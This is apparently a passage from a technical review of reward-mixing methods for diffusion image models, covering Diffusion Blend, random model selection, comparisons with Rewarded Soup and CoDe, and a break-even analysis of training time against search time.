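ε_mix = a · ε₁ + (1 − a) · ε₂

The blend should approximate a model trained on a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂. The argument replaces log E[exp(r/β) | x_t] with E[r/β | x_t], which is linear in the reward. Cheng and colleagues bound the resulting error and warn that the method may fail if β is very small. A second version blends one trained model with the base model, using the same formula as Reinforcement Learning Guidance.

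Mixing m rewards takes m denoiser calls per step. Picking one model at random for each step, with probabilities equal to the shares, takes only one. With a = 0.7 and 50 steps, the first model would run for about 35 steps and the second for about 15. Cheng and colleagues prove that random selection gives the same distribution as mixing when the steps are infinitely small. They rule out random selection for blending with the base model because w above 1 would require a negative probability, but the proof would still cover w between 0 and 1.

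They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 25 prompts about coloured objects and tested it on 1,000 similar ones. The rewards were ImageReward and VILA, an aesthetic score rescaled to run from −2 to 2. The table gives the results for equal shares. Rewarded Soup averages the two models' weights instead of their predictions.

| Method | ImageReward | VILA | Denoiser calls per step | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
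| Base model | −0.22 | −0.14 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Model trained for equal shares | 0.34 | 0.14 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.27 | 0.21 | 2 | 11.1 |
| Diffusion Blend, random choice | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Rewarded Soup | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1 | 5.5 |
| CoDe, 20 candidates | 0.30 | −0.04 | 20 | 185.3 |
| Gradient guidance | −0.08 | 0.14 | 1, plus backward pass | 121.6 |

The call counts don't include the second run for classifier-free guidance. Averaged over the two rewards, Diffusion Blend gained 0.42 over the base model, the same as a model trained for exactly this combination of rewards. CoDe gained 0.31 and gradient guidance 0.21, although the paper's text reverses the two comparisons. The random variant gained about 0.41 and took half as long as full blending. With four rewards, the average gains were 0.41 for full blending, 0.38 for the random variant and 0.05 for Rewarded Soup.

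Training had no real advantage over search when ImageReward was the only target, with the trained model scoring 0.41 and CoDe 0.40. When VILA was the only target, training was far ahead, scoring 0.47 compared with CoDe's 0.01. Cheng and colleagues use ImageReward to measure prompt faithfulness, but it was also a training target, and they report no independent check such as human ratings.

### When training is cheaper than search

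Training pays off once the time saved on images exceeds the time spent on training:

break-even number = training time / (search time per image − blended time per image)

Each of Cheng and colleagues' training runs generated about 96,000 images, which would take about 146 GPU-hours at 5.46 seconds per image. Generating in batches would reduce this figure, and updating the model's weights would add to it. Jena and colleagues report 32 GPU-hours for a DRaFT run (eight H100 cards for four hours). The next table uses these figures for a single reward and assumes that blending needs two model calls per step.

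| Search method replaced | Training (GPU-hours) | Seconds saved per image | Break-even number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOODL | 32 | about 1,740 | 66 |
| CoDe, 20 candidates | 146 | 174 | 3,000 |
| Gradient guidance | 146 | 110 | 4,700 |
| Best-of-4 | 32 | 2.5 | 46,000 |

The DOODL row uses Jena and colleagues' estimate that DOODL would take 775 GPU-hours for about 1,600 prompts, while their own method would take less than half an hour. The best-of-4 row is only illustrative, because it combines Jena and colleagues' training time with Singhal and colleagues' A100 timings for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CoDe row depends heavily on the implementation. Singh and colleagues ran candidates in parallel, and by their timings 20 candidates would take only about seven times as long as one ordinary image. At that ratio, the break-even number rises from 3,000 to about 19,000.

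These numbers are based on the assumption that both routes give equally good images, which is roughly true for CoDe and the trained model on ImageReward but not on VILA. They also apply to only one reward and one kind of prompt. In Cheng and colleagues' SDXL experiment, training for a single prompt, "an orange colored sandwich", took 72 A100-hours. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026) argues that trained models may not generalise to prompts unlike those in their training set. Its method needs no training because it estimates a search direction for each reward during sampling and mixes the directions. It required 1.8 to 2.7 times fewer reward queries than a separate search for every combination of rewards. Search can also give better results than training, as when Singhal and colleagues' steered small model scored higher on GenEval than a larger fine-tuned one.

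Faster training would lower the break-even number. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, RAM reaches a GenEval score of 0.95 about 50 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, the method that produced the three models in Jin and colleagues' table. A speedup of that size would divide that number by about 50. For someone who downloads a trained model, blending takes less computation than best-of-4 from the first image.

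*MIRO* (2025) trains its generator from the start to take desired reward scores as inputs, so the user can set the balance without running a second model. With a tuned aesthetic weight, it matched the GenEval score reached by using ImageReward to select from 128 samples. Fine-tuning an existing model to take these inputs worked slightly less well than training from scratch.
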